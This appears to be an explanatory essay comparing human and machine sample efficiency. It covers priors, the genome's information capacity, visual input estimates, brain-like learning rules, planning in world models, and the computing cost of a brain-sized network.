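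A toy problem shows how much a prior can matter. Suppose that objects have 20 yes-or-no features, such as red or not red, and a hidden rule sorts them into two groups. There are about a million possible objects. One learner allows for every possible rule, so it has to see nearly all the objects, because the ones it has seen give it no information about the rest. Another learner assumes that a single feature decides the group. That leaves only 40 rules, and each random example contradicts about half of the wrong ones, so more than 96 per cent of the time, ten examples are enough to leave only the right rule. Both learners discard any rule that an example contradicts, so the second needs about 100,000 times less data only because of its assumption. But if two features together decide the group, the second learner will never find the rule, however many examples it sees.

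People could get such assumptions from evolution or from earlier experience. A fair comparison has to include that experience in the learner's data, whereas evolution's trial and error happened before the learner was born.

### What players bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They designed a game in which the player fetches a key and reaches a door while avoiding spikes and a monster. They redrew it in ways that hid familiar cues but left the shortest solution unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

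| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading looks, such as a ladder drawn as fire | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks surround the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
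| All the visual cues about objects are missing | 20 | 40 |

General assumptions helped players more than specific knowledge did. They coped fairly well without knowing what a key or a spike looked like, but did much worse when they couldn't tell which things were objects or couldn't assume that similar-looking things behave alike. In the hardest version they wandered almost at random, and many gave up, so the 20-minute average may understate the difficulty.

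The redrawn games might simply have been harder to see. To check this, the researchers tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game with similar changes. It learned about equally fast in most versions, but needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things looked different. This is probably because its image network applies the same detectors everywhere in the image, which builds in an assumption of similarity.

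The smaller game also shows roughly how much of the gap these cues explain. People finished it in about 3,000 moves with the original textures and 6,500 with new ones, while the program needed about 4 million with either set. The change cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold here, as it did in the larger game, they would still need about 120 times fewer moves than the program.

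The rest of the gap could come from a better algorithm, a larger brain or other prior knowledge. Even in the hardest version tested, players knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also built a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys. They struggled to finish it themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. They didn't measure how other people did.

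Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, 30 players saw a princess, assumed she was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden elsewhere, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

Another way to test how much a prior matters is to give one to a machine. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a program called EMPA that has built-in assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals, for example that objects of the same kind behave alike and that objects affect one another only on contact. EMPA looks for the rules that best explain what has happened so far, then seeks out contacts whose effects it hasn't yet learned.

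With ten kinds of object, EMPA has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games to consider. Singling out one of them takes only about 125 bits of information, which a few hundred well-chosen moves can easily supply.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, in which every object appeared as a plain coloured block. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels completed times the levels completed per move. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. Double DQN, a standard deep learning program without these assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. EMPA has no large neural network, so learning these games quickly doesn't require anything like 100 trillion connections.

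But EMPA had help that people lacked. It received a list of objects, positions and collisions instead of an image. Its designers also expressed its hypotheses in the language that defines the games, so the right rules were nearly always among those it considered. Good assumptions alone were not enough, since EMPA failed many games when the researchers removed parts of its exploration or planning. Tsividis and colleagues leave open where people's assumptions come from and whether a machine could learn them from experience alone.

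Results from recent language models suggest that a machine can learn useful ones. In *Reason to Play*, Csaba, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave twelve games of the same type to eight models that write out their reasoning before they act. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so they had to work out each game from the record of play. Most took about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time, whereas deep learning programs trained from scratch took orders of magnitude more. By the researchers' measure, the best model's learning times were closer to people's than EMPA's.

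Even with a text description of the screen and general hints about how such games work, the most successful model solved 65 per cent of levels, compared with 75 per cent for people. Size also mattered. Within one family of models, a version with 9 billion parameters solved 11 per cent of levels and one with 397 billion solved 55 per cent, though larger models usually also learn more during training.

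Earlier learning could therefore explain most of the gap in games like these, and probably much of it in driving. It can't explain the gap in language in the same way. The models acquired their prior from trillions of tokens, while the 200 million words a person encounters by adulthood already include the words they learned from in childhood. If people start with a better prior for language, it must come from evolution or from experience other than words.

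### What can a genome pass on?

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. The synapses of the neocortex could store nearly 130,000 times as much. Because the genome has only about one bit for every 27,000 neocortical synapses, a child can't inherit a set of trained connection strengths the way a developer copies a finished model.

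The genome is too small to specify the brain's synapse strengths, but it could still encode a prior that greatly reduces the data people need, because a good prior can be far smaller than a trained network. The assumption that saved a factor of 100,000 in the toy problem can be stated in one sentence. A compact genetic rule can also affect billions of synapses, for example by determining which regions connect, when their connections can change or what a child finds rewarding. All the words a person encounters by adulthood contain about 100 megabytes of information, less than the genome's total capacity.

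The genome could also create structure by providing data to learn from. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained small image networks on up to 160,000 simulated images of such waves. The early layers became sensitive to edges and later ones to shapes, and successive layers responded to larger parts of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three properties, which the untrained networks lacked. Instructions for making waves would take up much less space in the genome than a description of every connection. However, the tests didn't measure how much less data the trained networks would need to learn about the real world.

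In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) tested whether inherited wiring reduces the text a language model needs. They trained a network with 124 million weights on 4 billion tokens of web text. They then removed the weakest 20 per cent of its connections, reset the rest to a fixed size while keeping their signs, and trained it again. After six such generations, about a quarter of the connections remained. They gave a new network only this pattern of positive and negative connections and trained it on a different 100 million tokens, about as much language as a child encounters by age ten.

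This network reached a lower loss than an ordinary network that had four times as many connections and was trained on the same small dataset. A network with equally sparse but random wiring did much worse than both, so the improvement came from the inherited pattern. In a further trial, the researchers started from 417 million weights and kept 109 million. After training on 100 million tokens, that network about matched an ordinary 124-million-weight network trained on 4 billion tokens, so the last generation needed about 40 times less data.

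This is good evidence that wiring can carry a useful prior without the exact strength of each connection. It doesn't show that a genome could carry the same prior, because describing the wiring takes about 130 million bits, roughly one per original weight. At the genome's rate of one bit per 27,000 connections, a network of that size would inherit only about 4,500 bits. The ancestor networks were also trained on the same kind of web text as their descendant. Human ancestors never heard modern English, so evolution could prepare children only for features that languages share. A stricter test would limit the inherited description to a few thousand bits and train the last generation on a language that its ancestors weren't trained on.

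### How much information comes through the senses?

Counting words leaves out nearly everything a child sees, hears and touches. In lecture slides from 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much data a child receives through sight. About 2 million nerve fibres leave the two eyes, and he assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second. Over the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake, that comes to about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or about 57 times as much as a text collection of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each.

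LeCun's rate is probably too high. Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea pig retinas in 2006 and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits per fibre, compared with LeCun's 80. Both eyes also see much the same scene, so the second may add only about 20 per cent more information. The table extends LeCun's and Koch's estimates to age 12, when a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds. It compares them with the 40 trillion tokens used to train Llama 4 Scout, counting each token as 4 bits of information.

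| | LeCun's rate | Rate from retinal measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Fibres per eye | 1 million | 1 million |
| Bits per second per fibre | 80 | 10 |
| Multiplier for two eyes | 2 | 1.2 |
| Bits per second in total | 160 million | 12 million |
| Total bits by age 12 | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Multiple of the text collection | 200 | 15 |

Even by the lower estimate, a child receives more raw information than a model trained on the largest published text collections. If every bit were equally useful, people would be less sample-efficient than language models, and there would be no gap for brain size to explain.

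But visual information is highly repetitive. A scene barely changes from one moment to the next, and a young child spends years in the same few rooms. If less than one bit in 15 is new, the child's advantage disappears. Much of what is new is also irrelevant to the skills in question, since a child can't learn grammar or arithmetic from the pattern of a carpet. Writers, by contrast, choose their words to tell people something. The comparison also leaves out the images that many frontier models now train on alongside text.

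People born blind provide a more direct test, because they learn language and reason about as well as sighted people. Byrnes estimates from memory that vision supplies more than 99 per cent of the information that reaches the brain. If so, a blind 12-year-old has received at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits, roughly a seventh of what the text collection contains. Deaf children who grow up with a sign language also become fluent without hearing speech. The amount of sensory data therefore can't be the main reason people need so few words.

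The senses could still help without adding many bits. A blind child handles objects, moves around and talks with other people, which may make words easier to learn. Byrnes goes further and says that deafblind people are basically as competent as anyone else, apart from tasks that need the missing senses. That is harder to assess, because many of them need intensive teaching through touch, and some causes of deafblindness also affect the brain. Even so, their achievements suggest that touch and contact with other people can support a lot of learning.

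### What happens when networks get the same input?

Researchers can give a network roughly the same input as an animal or a child, instead of converting sight into tokens. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) did this with newborn chicks in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* The chicks hatched in darkness and spent their first week in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one rotating through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week, they chose between that object and an unfamiliar one, and recognised the first object even from new angles.

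The researchers then built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded 80,000 images from a simulated chick moving through it. They trained transformers to give similar internal descriptions to images that occurred within 300 milliseconds of each other. Most of the networks recognised the object at least as well as the chicks, although they started from random weights, with no evolved visual system.

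The networks had some advantages. They went through their images 100 times, and a simple classifier trained on labelled images turned their internal descriptions into answers. In the main test, those labelled images showed both objects from 11 of the 12 ranges of view, whereas the chicks saw one object from one range in their first week. The networks still did about as well as the chicks when the classifier trained on a single range. The amount of input was also only roughly comparable. At ten images a second, 80,000 images cover about 2.2 hours, while the researchers estimate that a chick takes in about 430,000 images on its first day.

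Beyond a small minimum size, larger networks did not need noticeably fewer images on this task. Networks with three, six and nine layers improved almost identically as the number of images grew, and only a single-layer network did worse.

In a follow-up, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that networks that learned from the order of the images tended to succeed and fail on the same views as the chicks. This suggests that the resemblance goes beyond average scores. But recognising one of two objects is a simple task, and matching chicks at it tells us little about how people learn language.

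Word learning is more directly relevant to the question. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to match 37,500 transcribed utterances with the video frames that accompanied them. The test was to choose which of four pictures matched a word. The table compares this network with CLIP, a similar network trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and text from the web.

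| Test | Guessing | Child's recordings | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 concepts in scenes from the child's video | 25 | 61.6 | 66.7 |
| 64 concepts in new pictures on a white background | 25 | 34.7 | 99.4 |

CLIP had about 10,000 times as many examples. It scored only five percentage points higher on scenes from the child's own surroundings, but 65 points higher on pictures of unfamiliar objects. A network can therefore look very sample-efficient on familiar scenes and very inefficient on new ones. Brenden Lake, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that today's models don't need as much input as they get to make meaningful generalisations. The result on familiar scenes supports this, but the result on unfamiliar objects suggests that broad generalisation may still take much more data.

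The second row doesn't show that the network learned less efficiently than the child. The 61 hours cover about 1 per cent of the time the child was awake, and the network saw only still frames and couldn't point, touch or ask questions. But it read transcripts, so it didn't have to find the words in a stream of sound, and it went through the recordings repeatedly.

A newer model generalised much better from similar recordings. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained networks with up to a billion parameters on 868 hours of video from cameras that 34 children wore. They gave the network one frame and at most a tenth of the next, and trained it to predict the rest. To find an object's outline, they shifted a small patch of the object and checked what else moved in the network's prediction. Given views from two angles, the network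 was more than 90 per cent accurate at identifying which of two points was farther away. It also came close to leading systems at tracking motion and separating objects, without using labelled examples.

Training on only 132 hours from one child, about two weeks of waking time, gave similar results on most tasks. Another network design, V-JEPA2, did almost perfectly on the researchers' tests of simple physics after its usual training on a much larger video collection, but not after training on the children's recordings. So the training method made a large difference with the same input, and a good method needed recordings of only a tiny fraction of a childhood. But the researchers compared their network with other AI systems, not with children, and these visual tasks don't test language or reasoning.

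The small amount of recorded video limits such comparisons. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes the collection that Aw and colleagues used as the largest of its kind, but its 863 hours, spread over dozens of children, equal only about an eighth of the time one child is awake between 6 and 25 months. When a network trained on such video does worse than a toddler, too little experience could be as much the cause as too few parameters or a poorer algorithm.

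## Could the brain have a better learning algorithm?

One kind of network learned far more than another from the same recordings from children's cameras. The learning algorithm can therefore make a large difference even with the same data, and the brain's algorithm may be better than the one used in today's models.

People use "algorithm" to mean at least three things. One is the learning rule, which determines how each connection changes after an experience. Another is the objective, which is what the system learns to predict or seek, such as the next word or a reward. A third is how the learner uses its experience, including whether it plans, rehearses, chooses what to study and keeps learning. A brain could have a cruder learning rule than a language model and still need less data because of its objectives or its use of experience.

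### Why the brain probably doesn't use backpropagation

Backpropagation starts from the error at a network's output and works backwards. The error assigned to layer l is

δ(l) = [W(l+1)ᵀ δ(l+1)] × f′(l),

where W(l+1)ᵀ is the table of connection strengths into the next layer, read in reverse, and f′(l) is how sharply each neuron in layer l responds to a change in its input. Each connection then changes in proportion to the error of the neuron it leads to, multiplied by the activity of the neuron it comes from.

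The formula uses each connection strength twice, once to carry signals forward and once to carry errors back. A synapse mostly works in one direction, so the brain would need a second set of connections with matching strengths. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* that each layer also has to wait for the error from the layer after it, whereas neuroscientists think synapses change locally and in parallel. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* describes two more problems. The network must store its activity until the errors arrive, and it must keep its predictions fixed in the meantime, but learning signals strongly affect activity in living brains.

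These are reasons to think the brain uses a different learning rule, but they don't suggest that its rule is better. Knoche argues that a rule which evolved for slow, noisy cells with little global communication is unlikely to beat backpropagation on computer chips, which have none of those limits.

### Changing activity before connections

One proposed rule, prospective configuration, might still learn from fewer examples. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the path from sight to sound. The smell prediction uses part of the same path, so the bear also expects the salmon less.

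Prospective configuration changes the neurons' activity first and the connections afterwards:

1. The input neurons are held at what the bear saw, and the output neurons at what it heard and smelled.
2. The neurons in between adjust until the total squared mismatch is as small as possible. A neuron's mismatch is the difference between its activity and the activity that the previous layer predicts for it.
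3. Each connection changes in proportion to the remaining mismatch at the receiving neuron, multiplied by the activity of the sending neuron.

Every step uses only information from neighbouring neurons. Suppose that one neuron for sight feeds one hidden neuron, which feeds a neuron for sound and another for smell. All connections have strength 1, and each neuron's activity equals its input. The bear sees the river, so both predictions are 1, but the bear hears nothing, so the sound should have been 0. The hidden neuron settles at 2/3, the average of the 1 predicted from sight, the 0 that fits the silence and the 1 that fits the smell of salmon. The predicted smell is then 2/3 when it should be 1, so the connection to smell grows stronger, which makes up for most of the weakening elsewhere.

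The table shows the predictions after one update. The learning rates are 0.2 for backpropagation and 0.5 for prospective configuration, so that both correct the sound prediction by about the same amount.

| Prediction | Before | After backpropagation | After prospective configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound of water (should be 0) | 1 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Smell of salmon (should be 1) | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

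Song and colleagues tested the rule mainly on FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, using networks with 32 neurons in each hidden layer. The rule made fewer errors than backpropagation when pictures were scarce and when the network alternated between two tasks. It also did better when the network updated after every picture, as an animal must, instead of averaging over a batch. They compared errors at a given number of pictures but did not calculate how much less data the rule would need to match backpropagation. Each update also took more computing, since the network's activity usually needed about 60 rounds of adjustment to settle.

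Some evidence suggests that people learn this way. In one experiment, participants moved a stick that was pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Then, in a single trial, the background was red but the stick was pushed in the direction previously paired with blue. Afterwards, participants compensated differently on blue trials, even though the background in that single trial had been red. A small network trained by prospective configuration reproduced this change, because the push reactivated its hidden neuron for the blue background. The same network trained by backpropagation did not reproduce it. But the researchers had chosen the network's structure to suit the task, and other learning rules might reproduce the result too.

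### How brain-like rules do on large tasks

Results from small networks can be misleading, because several brain-like learning rules work well on simple images but fall behind on harder ones. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs that networks trained with different rules classified correctly. The figures come from Lin and colleagues and from Al Mubasher and Awad's survey *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026).

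| Learning rule | Network | Accuracy | Accuracy with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Mirror | ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 77.1 |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | ViT-Tiny | 66.3 | 73.6 |
| Nonlinear direct feedback alignment | ResNet-32 | 61.3 | 69.2 |
| Direct feedback alignment | ResNet-32 | 44.2 | 69.2 |
| Forward-Forward | Own design | 26.2 | 76.2 (ResNet-50) |

Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through fixed random connections. In October 2026, Lin and colleagues introduced a nonlinear version, which gives each layer a small helper network that learns to predict the final answer and uses it to work out the layer's error. However, their ImageNet networks still used ordinary backpropagation inside each of three blocks. A ResNet-32 split into 16 blocks and trained with the new method scored 50.5 per cent on CIFAR-100, compared with 68.0 per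 cent for backpropagation.

Weight Mirror (2019) comes closest to matching backpropagation's performance because it works the most like backpropagation. It learns backward connections that match the forward ones, then sends errors through them layer by layer. Forward-Forward sends no errors back and does much worse. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet task or on a GPT-type language model.

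Predictive coding networks, in which Song and colleagues tested their rule, have at least become easier to train. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained such networks with up to 128 layers, but on simple classification tasks.

The competing rules were trained on the same photographs, so lower accuracy means they learned less from the same data. No known brain-like rule has come near the thousandfold reduction in data that would explain the gap, and most learn less than backpropagation on large tasks. This fits Hinton's suggestion that backpropagation may be the better rule. The brain may still use a rule nobody has thought of, but there is more direct evidence that changing how a learner uses its experience can greatly reduce the data it needs.

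### Learning inside a model of the world

A program can need less real experience if it learns to predict what its actions will do, then practises on its own predictions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *EfficientZero V2* this way. One part of the network compresses the screen into a short description. Another predicts the next description and the reward that would follow a given action. A third suggests promising actions, and a fourth estimates how much reward is still to come.

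Before it acts, the program samples several actions, simulates what would follow, and runs more simulated steps for the actions that look best. It then trains itself to suggest the action that this search rated best, so its first suggestions improve. It also reprocesses old experience with its latest model, which can learn more from events that it modeled poorly at the time.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human score on 15 games. In Asterix it scored about 62,000 points, compared with 8,500 for the human.

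MuZero, an earlier program that also plans with a learned model, averaged 0.56 after the same amount of play. So changes in procedure more than quadrupled the average score without more data or a brain-sized network. BBF, which doesn't plan, averaged 2.25 with more parameters and more repetition of past experience than EfficientZero V2.

EfficientZero V2's failures were as large as its successes. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scored 100 points and the human scored nearly 70,000. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored zero, although some much weaker programs scored more than 20. Planning helps little if a program never finds a reward. A person can guess from the picture that the chicken should cross the road.

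Dreamer 4 applied the same idea to Minecraft, a game of exploring and building. As Knoche describes it, the program learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised entirely inside its simulation. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of decisions in sequence, and Dreamer 4 was the first program to do it without playing the real game during training. It clearly beat earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. It also needed records of the players' key presses for only 100 of those hours to learn most of what their actions did. That could be relevant to people, who spend far more time watching than acting. Still, a new player probably needs far less than 2,500 hours of Minecraft to find a diamond.

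Knoche describes a rough counterpart for text, which finds pairs of related documents in a fixed collection and trains a model to write one from the other. The model then writes new documents, which are added to the training text. For models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, this produced up to about 60 per cent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have produced. The method extracts connections between documents that ordinary training misses, but it requires more computing.

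### Does imagined practice count as practice?

Byrnes objects that such programs only replace real practice with simulated practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, played 40 million games against itself. Byrnes says that even if someone showed that it needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest internally, he would still care about the 40 million, because the program would still have needed that much practice.

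On robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 uses 32 imagined states for each decision, or about 3 million over 100,000 decisions, not counting its replays of old experience. By Byrnes's accounting, it is therefore much less sample-efficient than its two hours of play suggest.

He adds that people can't practise in this way on the same scale. Someone playing chess in their head pays little attention to their surroundings, so imagined experience mostly replaces real experience instead of adding to it. Replay during sleep is one exception, since it reuses experience when little new information is coming in.

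One reader of Knoche's essay suggested that people's simulations might be largely unconscious and run much faster than real time. People can also plan in large steps. For example, someone who imagines a trip to the shop doesn't imagine every leg movement. If a few such steps can stand for an hour of experience, a person could rehearse a lot in little time. Byrnes doubts that the brain runs unconscious simulations on this scale, and the reader based the idea mainly on computer science.

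Whether imagined practice should count depends on what we want to explain. If the question is why people need so little new information from the world, practising on predictions does reduce how much they need, and it doesn't require more connections. But if people do only a modest amount of imagined practice, it can't account for a gap of many thousandfold, and we still need to explain why they learn more per unit of practice.

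According to Knoche, Waymo trains its driving system on billions of simulated miles, and Tesla also uses a learned simulator. Their systems still need far more driving than a teenager does, so adding imagined practice has not been enough to close the gap.

### Choosing what to learn

A learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a machine has 1,024 settings and jams at every setting above some unknown limit. A learner that always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the limit in 10 tests. A learner that sees random settings has to wait until it has seen the two settings on either side of the limit, which takes about 1,500 examples on average. The saving comes entirely from choosing, since both learners reason equally well about what they see.

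This is called active learning, and people do it whenever they ask a question or practise the part of a piece of music they play badly. But a language model in pretraining predicts text that people wrote, whether or not it has already learned the content. Another reader of Knoche's essay expects developers to move towards training models on their own attempts, with feedback on their mistakes, and predicts that this will save both data and parameters.

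Nobody in that discussion estimates how much data active learning saves in learning a language. The machine is an extreme case, because each test rules out half the possibilities. A child who asks what an animal is called gets one useful word, but also overhears thousands of words a day that nobody chose for them. Having someone else arrange the material seems to help little, as Knoche notes that entrants in the BabyLM Challenge gained little from presenting text in a planned order.

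### Did evolution choose the right goals?

To choose well, a learner needs some sense of what is worth learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued on Patel's podcast that providing this sense may be evolution's most important contribution. For example, a baby born with an interest in voices would attend to speech long before understanding any of it. Knoche lists hunger, pain, social signals, curiosity and surprise among the inborn rewards that could steer learning.

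The best evidence from machines concerns curiosity. Agent57, an Atari program that rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in its test, including Montezuma's Revenge, where ordinary programs rarely find any reward. This shows that a simple inborn goal can make a hopeless problem solvable. But Agent57 had far more than two hours of play for each game, so it doesn't show that curiosity makes learning as fast as a person's.

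Such goals could easily fit in a genome, but the proposal is harder to apply to language, because a language model already gets feedback on how wrong its prediction was for every token. Inborn goals would have to help children select better examples, or learn something more useful from each one than which word comes next. According to Knoche, Byrnes also doubts that rewards explain much of the gap and thinks an undiscovered way of learning and planning with a world model explains more of it.

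### The cost of one more skill

Inborn goals and early experience might explain why a child learns a first language from so little data, but a trained language model also has earlier learning to build on. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that such models still need far too much data to learn one more skill. He writes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language.

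He points to the companies that supply AI laboratories with training material. For each skill, such as polishing a Word document or drafting a securities filing, hundreds of experts write example answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

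This is the strongest argument for a better algorithm, because priors don't explain it well. The model has already been trained on more code than any programmer has read, and more filings than any lawyer has. If a good prior were people's only advantage over machines, the model should learn a related skill at least as quickly as a person does.

The size of the difference is uncertain because Patel infers it from how much data laboratories choose to buy, not the least they could manage with. Laboratories also want a model to work reliably for millions of customers with slightly different requests, a standard most people never have to meet. A fair comparison would give a person and a model the same few lessons and test both on the same tasks.

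Models already do well in such comparisons when they learn from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Knoche notes that a frontier model can often pick up a new notation from one example, use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its manual once, and follow the conventions of a codebase within a session. The examples change the activity inside the network, and that activity shapes its answers. The reasoning models that worked out new video games about as fast as people in the experiments by Csaba and colleagues also learned this way.

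So a trained network can learn quickly, and Patel's example of the 100 professors covers only the slower process of changing its parameters. But learning from a prompt may not be equivalent to changing parameters. A model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, and the prompt has a limited length, whereas a person who spends a year in a new job can eventually use the skills without rereading the notes. In-context learning may also consist largely of selecting and combining abilities that the model already has, in which case it would work well for a new notation but badly for a skill that requires new ways of seeing a problem. And if prompts were enough to produce reliable professional work, laboratories would have less reason to pay so many experts.

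A sharper test would let a model study a textbook in its prompt, update its parameters using its own notes and exercises, and then remove the textbook. If the model kept the skill as well as a student does, then what models lack would be a way to move knowledge from prompts into parameters. Knoche expects that lasting, efficient learning will need both a method like this and planning in a world model, and that both will require a lot of computation for each real experience.

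### Is the brain a giant language model?

Byrnes thinks that the missing ingredients are more fundamental. Besides continual learning, planning and the circuits of the cortex, he points to "true" imitative learning, which language models have and brains lack. Pretraining directly adjusts a language model to produce the word that someone else wrote, but hearing a word doesn't directly adjust how a child moves their tongue. The child has to want to say the word, try it and notice what went wrong.

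Not all of these differences suggest that the brain learns more efficiently. Direct imitation provides a lot of information, so learning without it should be slower, unless trial and error teaches something that copying doesn't. The evidence is strongest for planning, since programs that plan have learned some games from very little play. Continual learning is plausible but less well tested. Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration reduced interference between old and new tasks, though only in small networks. The cortex's circuit is unusual, but it could still compute something ordinary.

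Byrnes's driving example is stronger evidence than the anatomy. He argues that if a known algorithm could learn to drive from a teenager's experience, someone would have used it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. This is good evidence that no known algorithm can do this at an affordable network size. It is weaker evidence about networks with 100 trillion parameters, because nobody has tried to train one on such experience. We therefore can't tell from the lack of a working system alone whether it would take a better algorithm, a bigger network or both.

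### Can size and algorithm be separated?

If a procedure works only in large networks, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose that four learners need the following numbers of examples to master the same task:

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procedure | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| Better procedure | 90,000 | 900 |

If we start with the small network and the ordinary procedure, switching to the better procedure saves almost no data, and enlarging the network then cuts the data needed a hundredfold. If we enlarge the network first, that cuts the data only about threefold, and the better procedure then cuts it another 33-fold. The total saving is the same, but how important size appears depends on which change we make first.

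Experiments have shown milder versions of this. Kim and colleagues found that making networks larger stopped helping under ordinary training, but kept helping once each size had the right amount of weight decay. Gwern Branwen's proposal assumes a much stronger dependence, in which drastic changes in learning rate help only in enormous networks. On an easy task, though, size can make a better learning rule unnecessary. Song and colleagues kept their networks small partly because very large ones classify more than 95 per cent of FashionMNIST correctly whichever rule they use.

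Predictive coding is the most interesting case, because size changes what the rule does. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, studied networks whose neurons respond in proportion to their input. They proved that, once activity has settled, predictive coding minimises the ordinary loss divided by a factor s. In networks with shortcuts between layers and suitably scaled connections,

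s ≈ 1 + c × (depth / width),

where c is a constant. As a network becomes much wider than it is deep, s approaches 1 and the changes in its connections approach those of backpropagation.

This could explain why Song and colleagues found an advantage that might not exist in a brain. Their networks had 15 layers of 64 neurons, a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.23. Innocenti and colleagues compare the brain's six cortical layers with its 5,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, which gives a ratio of about 0.001. If their result applies to the brain, the brain's size would let a local rule do what backpropagation does, but would also remove any advantage the rule had in small networks.

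This may not hold for the brain, because signals pass through many cortical areas one after another and loop back through them, which probably makes its effective depth much greater than six. The proof also covers only networks whose units respond in proportion to their input. Innocenti and colleagues found close agreement with backpropagation in ordinary image networks and small transformers too, but they trained each for only 100 steps. They kept training short because activity in the deepest networks took up to 100,000 rounds of adjustment to settle.

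## What would each explanation mean for the computing and data that AI needs?

If people learn from little data because their brains have so many synapses, a machine that learns as they do would need perhaps 100 trillion parameters or more, and developers would need the hardware to train it. If the reason is instead a better learning algorithm, developers would have to discover one like it, but present hardware may be more than enough.

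### The cost of a brain-sized network

At six operations per parameter for each token, one pass by a network of 100 trillion parameters through a person's 200 million tokens takes

(6 × 10¹⁴) × (2 × 10⁸) = 1.2 × 10²³ operations,

and a hundred passes take 1.2 × 10²⁵. This counts only words. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel puts everything a person senses by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. One pass through 100 billion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

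Training the same network compute-optimally takes far more data and computing. At 20 tokens per parameter, it requires 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations and 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, 50 times the 40 trillion used to train Llama 4 Scout.

A LessWrong user worked out a version that needs less computing, a mixture-of-experts model with 250 trillion parameters that uses about 8 trillion of them for each token. The user started from the 40 tokens per parameter that suited Llama 3, then multiplied by six to allow for sparsity and by 1.5 because the best ratio seems to rise slowly with computing. This gives about 350 tokens per active parameter, or 2,700 trillion tokens in total. The user estimates that training would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, although these figures imply about 1.3 × 10²⁹, and thinks it would need a $300 billion system built from 2029 hardware.

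According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest known training run is for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Laboratories rarely publish such figures, so outsiders estimate them from hardware. An online discussion, *my picture of the present in ai*, assumes that a leading laboratory could run 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months at 40 per cent of their top speed, which gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations.

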